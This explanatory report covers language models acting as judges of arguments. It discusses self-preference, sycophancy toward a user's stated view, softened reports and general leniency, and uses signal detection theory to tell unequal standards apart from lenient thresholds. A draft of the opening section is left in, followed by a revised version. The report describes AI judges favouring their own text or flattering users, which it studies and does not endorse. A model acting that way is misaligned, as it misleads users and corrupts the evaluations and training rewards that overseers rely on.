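# Self-preference and stance-conditioned bias when language models judge arguments

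## How do language models judge arguments, and whom might they favour?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to a prompt. Researchers call a model a *judge* when the prompt gives it a text to rate, to compare with another, or to accept or reject. The text may be a quiz answer, a piece of code, a translation or, as in this report, an argument. The judge replies with a letter, a number, or a yes or no, sometimes with a few sentences of reasons.

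Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the approach its lasting name, "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. They wanted to evaluate chat assistants on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel post about Hawaii. These requests have no single right answer for a rule-based program to check against, and human raters are slow and expensive. Rule-based checking can also fail when there are right answers. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, used trivia questions and pointed out that a program looking for an exact match will reject correct replies that are worded differently.

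Developers use language model judges both to evaluate models and to train them. In evaluation, judges score benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare systems. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, contains 5,000 test cases with 48,562 separate yes-or-no criteria, which would be hard for doctors to grade afresh for every new model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer earns a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded kind more likely. A judge can supply the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several such arrangements, including SSR-Zero, a translation system in which the same model alternates between translating and judging the translations. If a judge favours its own text, the bias could do the most damage in a loop like this, because each round of training would reward whatever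 the model already favours.

Teachers and researchers also use judges on essays. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, drafted scores for argument essays using the official rubric of an American school exam, which gives one point for the thesis, four for evidence and commentary, and one for sophistication. One of the researchers then reviewed the scores and decided the final grades. Judges can also assess the feedback students receive. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) describes a system in which a judge checks the feedback on an essay against a checklist, item by item, and the result becomes a training reward for the model that writes the feedback. Outside research, anyone can paste an essay into a chatbot and ask whether the argument is sound.

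### Three formats

In the *pairwise* format, the judge sees two texts and picks one. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) gave models two short arguments on the same topic, labelled A and B. They asked which was "logically" stronger and told the models to reply only with A, B or Tie. In other runs they replaced "logically" with "rhetorically" or "dialectically". They used 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics, with 13,952 pairs to compare.

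A pile of such verdicts does not yet give any argument a score. To get scores, Ocampo and his co-workers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method, which assigns each argument i a strength γᵢ so that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument of strength 3 should then beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts and ranks the arguments by them. A tie counts as one win for each side. A known hazard of this format is that a judge may favour whichever text comes first. Zheng and colleagues deal with this by running each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and declaring a winner only if the same text wins both times.

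A judge can also give a single text a mark on a *scale*. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) did this with 631 debate speeches of about 600 words each, on topics such as whether to raise fuel tax. The judge rated how far it agreed with the statement "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Fifteen people had already rated each speech on the same statement, so the researchers could compare the judge's ratings with theirs.

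The remaining format is the *rubric*, a list of criteria that the judge ticks if the text meets them. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave the judge a conversation and a criterion, for example that the sentence is all in lower case, and required it to answer true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the judge should answer true only if the text meets all of them. The text's score is the share of criteria met, or a weighted sum. Some criteria are negative, meaning that they name a fault and the text loses points if the judge ticks them.

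*RealMath-Eval* (2026) links pairwise comparison with collecting preferences, and the scoring of single texts with reward models, rubric grading and educational feedback, where the absolute score matters. The format also limits which biases a study can detect. If a judge is equally generous to every text, a pairwise test won't show it, because the generosity cancels out. Scoring single texts can show it, but only if there is an independent standard for what each text deserved. A few lines of code can supply that standard for a criterion like "all in lower case", but for hardly any criterion of a good argument.

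### Support, truth and persuasion

An argument offers premises (reasons) for a conclusion. A judge can assess whether the premises support the conclusion, whether the conclusion is true, and whether the argument will persuade an audience, and the answers may differ. "Paris is the capital of France, because it has a famous tower" has a true conclusion but almost no support for it. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" has a false conclusion but is *valid*, meaning that if the premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true. An advertisement may persuade people without giving them any real reasons.

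Researchers who study argument quality mostly work from a taxonomy that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. It has a logical part, a rhetorical part and a dialectical part. The logical part, *cogency*, is closest to what a philosophy teacher would mark. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) has its components in plain words:

- *Acceptability*: the reasons are individually believable.
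- *Relevance*: the reasons, assuming they are true, bear on the conclusion.
- *Sufficiency*: the reasons, assuming they are true, are enough to draw the conclusion, with no further reason needed.

The words "assuming they are true" let a judge assess how well the premises support the conclusion without first deciding who is right. A judge that recognises a premise as false has good grounds to mark the argument down for acceptability, but the truth of the conclusion is not a component of cogency.

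The rhetorical part, *effectiveness*, concerns persuasive power and covers clarity, arrangement, fitting style, emotional appeal and how trustworthy the author seems. The dialectical part, *reasonableness*, concerns what the argument contributes to a debate, including whether it answers foreseeable objections. The conclusion's plausibility can re-enter the assessment here. The simplified definitions just mentioned treat an argument as globally acceptable if the reasons and the conclusion together could be true, whereas Ocampo and colleagues treat it as acceptable if the target audience would accept it.

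*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes *overall quality* as a rating that reflects a subjective weighting of the taxonomy's fourteen other dimensions. Two judges could therefore agree on all fourteen and still give different overall ratings without either being mistaken.

Many prompts in use have the model judge something like overall quality, or don't specify a criterion. The default scoring prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and calls for a single score from 1 to 10. The official essay scale reproduced in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) covers reasons and evidence, organisation, varied language and freedom from errors in a single mark from 1 to 6. The debate prompt of Sternlicht and colleagues tells the judge to imagine being in the audience of a speaker who aims to persuade, and then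 to say whether the speech is "good". That could mean well supported or likely to persuade the audience, and both seem to me fair readings of the word.

The text above is an unfinished draft that ran into my working notes. The complete section below replaces it.

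## How do language models judge arguments, and whom might they favour?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to a prompt. Researchers call a model a *judge* when the prompt contains a text and an instruction to rate it, compare it with another, or accept or reject it. The text may be a quiz answer, code, a translation or an argument, which is the case this report covers. The judge replies with a verdict (a letter, a number, a yes or a no) and sometimes brief reasons.

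In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the approach its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They wanted to evaluate chat assistants on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel post about Hawaii. These requests have no single right answer for a rule-based program to check against, and human raters are slow and expensive. LLM judges are also useful when right answers exist. In *Judging the Judges*, which uses trivia questions, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) point out that a program that looks for matching words can fail correct replies.

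Model developers use language models as judges to score benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. One benchmark, HealthBench, covers medical conversations and has 5,000 test cases with 48,562 separate yes-or-no criteria (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). It would be hard to have doctors do this grading again for every new model.

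Judges are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kind more likely. A judge can supply that reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several such arrangements, including SSR-Zero, a translation system in which a single model alternates between translating and judging. If a judge favours its own text, such a loop could do real damage, because each round of training would reward whatever the model already rates highly.

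Language models also judge essays. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of writing with AI help, a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, drafted scores for argument essays, and a researcher then reviewed them and settled the grades. The scores followed the official rubric of an American school examination, which gives one point for the thesis, four for evidence and commentary, and one for sophistication. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) describes a system in which a judge assesses the feedback on an essay against a checklist, item by item, and the result becomes a training reward. Outside research, anyone can paste an essay into a chatbot and ask whether the argument holds up.

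### Three formats

In the *pairwise* format, the judge sees two texts and picks one. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) gave models two short arguments on the same topic, labelled A and B, and asked them to decide which was "logically" stronger and to reply only with A, B or Tie. In other runs, they replaced "logically" with "rhetorically" or "dialectically". They used 13,952 pairs drawn from 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics.

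A pile of such verdicts does not yet give any argument a score. For that the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method, which assigns each argument i a strength γᵢ so that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument of strength 3 should then beat an argument of strength 1 three times out of four. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts and ranks the arguments by strength. A tie counts as one win for each side. A judge may favour whichever text comes first, so Zheng and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and declare a winner only if the same text wins both times.

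A judge can also rate a single text on a *scale*. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 631 debate speeches of about 600 words each, on topics such as whether to raise fuel tax. The judge rated its agreement with the statement "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Fifteen people had already rated each speech in the same way, so the researchers could compare human and machine ratings.

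The remaining format is the *rubric*, a list of criteria that the judge ticks or leaves blank. Pombal and colleagues showed the judge a conversation and a criterion, such as that a sentence is all in lower case, and required it to answer true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the judge should answer true only if the text meets all of them. The text's score is the share of criteria it meets, or a weighted sum. Some criteria are negative, which means that they describe a fault and ticking them lowers the score.

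*RealMath-Eval* (2026) links comparison to collecting preferences, and links the scoring of single texts to reward models, rubric grading and educational feedback, where the absolute mark matters. The format also limits which biases a study can detect. A judge that is generous to everybody can look normal in a pairwise test, because the generosity applies to both texts and cancels out. Scoring on a scale can reveal the generosity, but only if there is an independent standard for what the text deserved. A few lines of code can provide that standard for a criterion like "all in lower case", but few criteria for a good argument can be checked this way.

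### Support, truth and persuasion

An argument offers premises (reasons) for a conclusion. One can ask whether the premises support the conclusion, whether the conclusion is true, and whether the argument will persuade an audience, and the answers can differ. "Paris is the capital of France, because it has a famous tower" has a true conclusion, but the premise barely supports it. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is *valid*, meaning that if the premises were true the conclusion would have to be true, but its conclusion is false. A good advertisement may persuade people without offering any real premises.

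Much research on argument quality works from a taxonomy that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. It has a logical part, a rhetorical part and a dialectical part. The logical part, *cogency*, is closest to what a philosophy teacher would mark. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) has its components in plain words:

- *Acceptability*: the reasons are individually believable.
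- *Relevance*: the reasons, assuming they are true, bear on the conclusion.
- *Sufficiency*: the reasons, assuming they are true, are enough to draw the conclusion.

A judge assesses support by assuming the premises are true, and so doesn't need to decide first who is right. The truth of the conclusion is not a component of cogency, but a judge with good evidence that a premise is false has grounds to mark the argument down for acceptability.

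The rhetorical part, *effectiveness*, is about persuasive power and covers clarity, arrangement, a fitting style, emotional appeal and how trustworthy the author seems. The dialectical part, *reasonableness*, is about how the argument contributes to a debate, including whether it answers foreseeable objections. Judgements of reasonableness can again depend on how plausible the conclusion is. Under the simplified definitions quoted above, an argument is globally acceptable if the reasons and the conclusion together could be true, whereas Ocampo and colleagues count it as acceptable if the target audience would accept it.

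*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) says that the rating for *overall quality* reflects a subjective weighting of the other fourteen dimensions in the taxonomy. Two judges could therefore agree on all fourteen and still give different overall ratings without either being mistaken.

Many prompts in use have the judge rate something like overall quality, or leave open which quality to rate. The default scoring prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and requires a single score from 1 to 10. The official essay scale in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) combines reasons and evidence with organisation, varied language and freedom from errors in a single score from 1 to 6. In the debate prompt of Sternlicht and colleagues, the judge has to imagine being in the audience of a speaker who aims to persuade,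 and then rate whether the speech is "good". That could mean either well supported or likely to persuade the audience.

Even a narrower prompt may not limit a model to judging the intended dimension. Ocampo and colleagues concede that their instructions did not tell the models to ignore the other dimensions, and that a model might mistake confident phrasing for logical strength. Whether extra credit for a true conclusion counts as bias depends on what the model was asked to judge. Such credit is at least arguable when the question is whether a speech is good, but it is an error when the question is whether the premises, once granted, are enough to support the conclusion.

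### One argument, four presentations

An invented example will help to keep these things apart. Suppose a judge receives this argument:

> Our school should require uniforms. Bullying harms pupils, so a school should choose the dress rule that leads to less of it. Hillside School, across town, brought in uniforms last September, and reports of bullying there fell by a third over the following year, so uniforms reduce bullying.

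The flaw is in the step marked by "therefore". Reports fell after the uniforms arrived, but the argument gives no reason to think the uniforms caused the fall. Hillside may have hired a new head teacher that year, or changed how it records complaints. Some readers will also dispute the second sentence because they think comfort or cost should count too, but that is an objection to a premise, and the flaw remains even if they accept every premise. The argument might still persuade parents, but in the taxonomy's terms its premises are believable and relevant without being sufficient.

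A rubric could contain the criterion "The argument rules out other explanations for the fall in bullying", and the right answer would be no. On a five-point scale for logical support, 2 seems about fair. Now present the argument in four ways:

| Presentation | What the judge receives | Possible source of favour |
|---|---|---|
| No label | The argument alone | None added; this is the baseline |
| Judge's own text | The argument, with a note that the judge wrote it | Authorship |
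| User's view | The argument, with the user's remark "I firmly believe our school should require uniforms" | The user's stated view |
| Reversed conclusion | A matching argument against uniforms, with no label | The model's own view |

In the reversed version, Hillside *dropped* its uniform last September, reports of bullying again fell by a third, and the author concludes that dropping uniforms reduces bullying and that our school should not require them. The length, the figure and the flaw are the same. A judge that assesses only how well the evidence supports the conclusion should give all four presentations the same mark, and should call a tie if it compares the original with its reverse.

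A judge shows *self-preference*, a bias based on *authorship*, when it rates its own text above equally good text by others. The simplest way to test for this is to tell the judge "you wrote this", because the wording of the text stays fixed, but the test is somewhat artificial. In many studies, the judge did write the text and isn't told so. The texts then differ in style as well as author, and the researchers have to show that they were equally good.

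The *user's stated view* matters because of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to believe or want. In the example, the user agrees with the argument but didn't write it. Someone who pastes in their own essay both wrote it and believes its conclusion, so a high mark could be a response to either the authorship or the belief.

The *model's own view* means only the side of a question that a model tends to take when the user gives no hint of an opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) separates this from sycophancy. It measures sycophancy by how often the model's verdict matches the view of a user who agrees or disagrees with a claim, and what it calls positioning by how often the model takes a side when the user is neutral. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses the term "prior beliefs" for a model's own leanings.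 The result of the reversed version can't be interpreted without first finding out which way the judge leans on school uniforms, if it leans at all.

*Stance-conditioned bias* is a change in an argument's rating caused by whose opinion the argument supports, the user's or the model's own. Suppose the judge gives the unlabelled argument for uniforms a 2, and then gives it a 4 once the user says they favour uniforms. The argument has not changed, so the user's opinion raised the rating, but it is much less clear how. The judge may be applying an *unequal standard*, by requiring less evidence, looking less hard for faults or scoring something other than how well the argument supports its conclusion. Or it may assess the argument as before but give the user a kinder rating, which is a *softened report*.

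Suppose instead that all four presentations get a 4. That is too high for an argument with a central gap, but the grader overrates every version equally, which is *general leniency*. A researcher who had tested only the version with the user's remark could not have distinguished this case from the previous one, because the score is 4 in both. Similarly, a judge that often overrates its own output may be lenient with all output, so Pombal and colleagues test for self-preference by comparing that rate with the rate at which the judge overrates the output of unrelated models. Tests for bias towards particular opinions need the same comparison, to show whether the grader applies a weaker test to the favoured version of an argument or is lenient with every version.

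## What distinguishes an unequal standard from leniency?

If a judge gives the uniforms argument a 4 where a 2 would be fair, a researcher can't tell why from the mark alone and needs a sound argument to compare with the flawed one. Suppose a city picks twenty of forty schools by lottery to bring in uniforms, and over the next year reports of bullying fall by a third in those twenty and stay level in the rest. An argument that uniforms reduce bullying is much stronger if it relies on this result than if it relies on Hillside, because the lottery spreads new head teachers and new ways of recording complaints across both groups by chance. The researcher then writes a matching pair against uniforms, one flawed and one sound, and has the judge pass or fail all four texts. Repeating this over many topics gives each side a *true acceptance rate*, which is the share of sound texts that the judge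 passes, and a *false acceptance rate*, which is the share of flawed texts that it passes.

At least five patterns can lie behind an undeserved pass.

A judge that shows *general leniency* passes the Hillside argument regardless of its conclusion or author. Its false acceptance rate is equally high on both sides.

In a *softened report*, the judge assesses the argument as before but tells a user who favours uniforms that the case is strong. If the same judge is asked to fill in a form that only an examiner will read, with the user's remark still in view, the mark should drop back to 2.

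A judge with a *lower threshold* for arguments supporting uniforms detects that Hillside offers no comparison group whichever side the author takes, but rejects the argument for that flaw only when the author opposes uniforms. It also accepts some sound arguments for uniforms that it would otherwise have narrowly rejected, so its acceptance rates for flawed and sound arguments both rise on that side.

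*Uneven scrutiny* should be visible in the judge's comments. The judge tells the opponent of uniforms that Hillside may have had a new head teacher, but when it responds to the supporter, it praises the fall of a third and doesn't mention the gap. The judge rates the lottery argument about equally well on either side because that argument has no central fault to overlook, so only the false acceptance rate needs to rise.

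With a *changed criterion*, the judge in effect decides whether uniforms reduce bullying instead of whether the evidence supports that claim. It passes both arguments for uniforms and fails both arguments against them, so replacing the Hillside story with the lottery makes little difference.

Of the five patterns, only a lower threshold, uneven scrutiny and a changed criterion are unequal standards, though a real judge could mix several of the five.

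### Fourteen lenient judges

Leniency alone can make a judge nearly useless for filtering out bad output. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project page at the National University of Singapore, reports that language models recognised correct output more than 96% of the time but caught incorrect output less than 25% of the time. The figures come from *Beyond Consensus*, by Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in which fourteen models wrote feedback to help fix 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All fourteen models then labelled the feedback, their own included, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, counting a comment as invalid if its suggestion was wrong or if it referred to code that the program didn't contain.

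Catching less than 25% of invalid feedback means a false acceptance rate above 75%. The project page attributes both figures to all fourteen models, but Jain and colleagues report them only as typical. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any judge, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the least of any judge.

The problem did not show in overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that recognised 96% of valid comments and caught 25% of invalid ones would label about 91% of all comments correctly, slightly less than the 92.5% it would get by approving every comment unread.

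None of this is evidence of favouritism. The published rates cover only the feedback that the human experts labelled. Eight of the fourteen judges wrote none of that feedback, and for the other six the rates pool verdicts on their own comments with verdicts on the comments of the other five. The researchers also propose a correction for leniency, which starts from the equation

P(judge says "valid") = g × (true acceptance rate) + (1 − g) × (false acceptance rate),

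where g is the share of a model's feedback that really is valid. They assume that a judge's two rates stay about the same whichever model wrote the feedback, which amounts to assuming that the leniency is general. With some human labels for calibration, the method estimated g to within 1.2 percentage points at worst. That is only weak evidence against self-preference, however. If a judge passed 95% of its own invalid comments and 75% of other models', its approval rate for its own feedback would rise by just 1.5 points, and thirteen other judges would dilute even that.

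Language models are also not always lenient. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) documents models rejecting correct programs when asked to check code against its requirements. Thakur and colleagues report that their trivia judges tended to be lenient, but the judges that agreed best with humans wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted. A single leniency score can hide such errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines leniency as the judge's average total on a checklist minus the true total, so a judge could score zero while making many mistakes in both directions.

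### Unequal standards in people

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, tested whether people examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. They recruited 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the findings between the two methods for half the students, so that a difference in quality between the methods could not explain the ratings. Both supporters and opponents rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing.

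General leniency or harshness can't explain this result, because either would have affected a student's ratings of both studies. But we can't tell from the ratings alone which unequal standard the students applied. They may have required less of the study they agreed with, looked less hard for its faults, or simply rated its conclusion.

Lord, Ross and Lepper also reported that the students' views moved further apart, but this finding has held up less well. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found a substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), however, describes polarization as real but infrequent.

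Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) came closer to measuring the threshold itself. Decision Science News relays the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of their work in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. The researchers told participants that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who believed green meant healthy, and for whom an unchanged strip was therefore bad news, waited much longer before they accepted the result.

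In another of their experiments, participants assessed a student's intelligence by turning over cards with mostly damning information about him, and could stop once they had decided. According to Decision Science News, those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going, looking for something positive.

Stopping early fits a lower threshold, since less evidence was enough for the welcome conclusion. The fit isn't perfect, because a higher threshold can also lead to extra scrutiny, as someone who keeps looking has more chances to find a fault or an excuse. A judge that receives a whole essay at once has no comparable stopping point. A researcher could create one by presenting the evidence one piece at a time and recording when the judge is ready to decide.

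*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) measured how people search for faults in arguments. In two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried to refute them more extensively, and judged them weaker. The time and refutations are more direct evidence of uneven scrutiny than a rating could be, because they record what people did to reach their judgments. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to count the objections it raises to each side. These experiments don't settle whether it is unreasonable to look harder at a surprising argument.

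### Ability and threshold

Researchers often have only the judge's verdicts to work with. With *signal detection theory*, they can use those verdicts to measure the judge's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones separately from its readiness to say yes.

The theory treats the judge's impression of each text as a number. Sound texts tend to get higher numbers than flawed ones, but the two sets of numbers form overlapping bell curves, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. The judge passes every text whose number lies above its cut-off. If H is the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate, then

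d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The *sensitivity*, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A judge that tells sound arguments from flawed ones more reliably has a larger d'. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves, and is unrelated to the criteria in a rubric. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting.

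Suppose a judge passes 80% of sound texts and 20% of flawed texts when other authors wrote them. Here are two ways in which it might treat its own texts differently:

| Texts | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other authors' | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Its own, with a lower threshold | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1.73 | −0.61 |
| Its own, with uneven scrutiny | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |

With the lower threshold, the curves stay where they were and the cut-off moves down by about 0.6. The judge accepts more texts of both kinds, and d' barely changes (the small rise comes from using round figures for H and F). With uneven scrutiny, the judge overlooks faults in its own flawed texts, so their curve moves up towards the curve of the sound ones. The judge has more trouble telling its flawed texts from its sound ones, and d' falls by about a third.

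The false acceptance rate doubles in both cases, so a measure based on that rate alone can't distinguish them. Some published measures of self-preference have this limitation, such as the one in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which measures how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer by another model.

A negative c can also occur when the cut-off hasn't moved. In the bottom row, the curve for flawed texts has moved up, which puts the midpoint between the curves above the unchanged cut-off. So c should always be read together with d'.

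Under general leniency, H might be 0.93 and F 0.40 for everyone's texts, whichever side they argue. If the judge changes its criterion completely and passes 85% of the arguments on the favoured side regardless of their support, H and F are both 0.85 and d' is zero. A partial change of criterion would lower d' less and could look just like uneven scrutiny. Telling the two apart would require testing whether the mark changes with the plausibility of the conclusion when the evidence stays the same.

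In the Singapore figures, a judge with H at 0.96 and F at 0.75 has a d' of 1.08 and a c of −1.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with H at 0.838 and F at 0.465, has a d' of 1.07 and a c of −0.45. By this calculation, Gemini caught twice as much invalid feedback because it was stricter. It was no better at distinguishing invalid feedback from valid, and it rejected more of the valid feedback.

### Where the two numbers mislead

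The comparison only works if the texts on the two sides are equally hard to judge. A strong model may make subtler mistakes than the models it is compared with, which would lower its d' for its own texts even if it were unbiased. Showing the judge identical texts with different author labels avoids this problem. Otherwise, the researcher needs many texts and has to match them for the severity of their flaws. With 100 sound and 100 flawed texts on each side, and no texts shared between sides, the drop in d' from 1.68 to 1.09 has a standard error of about 0.28, so even a difference this large would barely be statistically significant.

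The acceptance rates depend only on where the cut-off lies relative to the curves. Moving both curves up by 0.6 changes H and F in the same way as moving the cut-off down by 0.6. A judge that finds every text on the favoured side a little better, whether sound or flawed, therefore produces the same rates as a judge that requires less of that side. A softened report can also produce these rates if it turns borderline failures into passes. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence, such as the judge's comments or its private marks.

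The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. A long dispute about human reasoning shows how much can depend on this. In experiments on *belief bias*, people decide whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises, and their answers depend partly on whether they find the conclusion believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) found that people accepted 89% of valid and 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, a gap of 18 points. With unbelievable conclusions, they accepted 56% and 10%, a gap of 46 points. Many psychologists concluded that people reason more carefully when they dislike an argument's conclusion, which would be uneven scrutiny.

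Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) challenged this, objecting that subtracting percentages assumes an unrealistic picture of how people decide. They asked participants how confident they were as well as whether they accepted the argument. Each level of confidence works like a separate cut-off, so they got several pairs of H and F where earlier experiments had one. They found that believable conclusions made people more willing to accept arguments but no worse at telling valid ones from invalid ones.

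The 1983 figures show why the width of the curves matters. The equal-width formula gives a d' of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones, which seems to support the older view. But if impressions of valid arguments vary more than impressions of invalid ones, moving the cut-off changes z(H) less than z(F). If z(H) changes by 0.59 for each unit of z(F), a single level of ability accounts for all four percentages, and only the cut-off differs. This doesn't prove that only the cut-off moved, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points, but one H and one F per side aren't enough to rule it out.

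Klauer and Kellen (2011) replied that a different type of model could also produce the curves that Dube and his co-authors had found. In this model, people either detect whether an argument is valid or guess, and they use the confidence scale flexibly. The shape of the curves therefore didn't settle whether belief affects the reasoning itself. Trippas and colleagues (2018) then pooled 22 studies with confidence ratings, covering 993 people. They found no systematic asymmetry of the kind that unequal widths would cause, which is reassuring for anyone who has only yes-or-no data. Believability had no overall effect on people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but it did have an effect that depended on individual differences between reasoners.

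Language models show belief bias as well, at least in their accuracy. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared problems where logic agrees with intuition and problems where it doesn't. Twelve of 14 models did better when they agreed, by 10.81 percentage points on average across all 14. Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, fell from 82.0% to 35.2%, while GPT-OSS-20B went only from 99.2% to 98.4%. Such a gap doesn't reveal its cause. If a test has equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments with believable (b) and unbelievable (u) conclusions, then

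gap in accuracy = [(H_b − H_u) + (F_b − F_u)] / 2,

which is just the average rise in acceptance that a believable conclusion brings. A lower cut-off would produce it, and so would a loss of ability on the believable side.

The reassurance from human data may not carry over to machines. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on trivia questions in 168,000 trials, using the probability each model gave to its own answer as a measure of confidence. In all 42 conditions the curves were unequal in width, with z(H) rising by roughly 0.5 to 0.85 for each unit of z(F). These models weren't judging other people's arguments, and the measure of confidence also reflects how fluent an answer is. Still, if the figure were 0.6 in the invented example, a judge that only lowered its cut-off, raising F from 0.20 to 0.40, would have an H of 0.88. Under the standard formula,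 d' would fall from 1.68 to 1.45, and a researcher could mistake the lower cut-off for uneven scrutiny. Graded ratings help because they let the researcher estimate the relative widths instead of assuming them.

Cacioli also tried to move the cut-off directly, with prompts that told the models to be liberal or conservative. The conservative prompt shifted c only slightly and also reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Changes in the cut-off that leave sensitivity unchanged may be rarer in language models than the theory suggests.

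### Signal detection studies of judges

In 2026 several researchers applied these measures to models acting as judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Of the proposed answers, 84 were correct and 96 were incorrect. The researchers presented the same answers with and without a plausible-sounding explanation.

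Without an explanation, the judges accepted on average 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of incorrect ones. With a plain explanation, they accepted 87.4% and 70.3%. The criterion fell by 0.39 on average, while sensitivity showed no clear change. Accuracy dropped by less than two points, because the correct answers that the judges no longer rejected largely offset their extra mistakes on incorrect ones. Twelve of the 14 judges became more lenient. An explanation borrowed from a different question made all 14 stricter, so extra text alone does not explain the rise in acceptance.

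Cai and colleagues conclude that plausible explanations lower the standard for accepting an answer. The rates are consistent with that conclusion, but they are equally consistent with the explanations making every answer look better while the standard stays the same.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the other direction. They had five models judge whether restaurant recommendations met a customer's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the judge was always shown a review that exposed the fault. The researchers varied how much the recommending assistant claimed to have checked, from nothing to a long account that falsely claimed to have verified the broken requirement.

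Chen and colleagues report c with the opposite sign from Cai and colleagues. Cai and colleagues count acceptance as the "yes" response, as in the formulas above, so a lower c means a judge that accepts more readily. Chen and colleagues count rejection as "yes", so a hit is a flawed recommendation that the judge rejects, and a false alarm is a correct one that it rejects. Switching conventions turns c into −c and leaves d' unchanged. As the assistant's account grew longer, Chen and colleagues' c went from −0.94 to −1.58, which is a rise from 0.94 to 1.58 on the acceptance scale. A reader who missed the reversal would mistake the harshest judges for the most lenient. Outside judging, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same two formulas with "yes" meaning that a model refuses a request, so a low c there means a model that refuses often.

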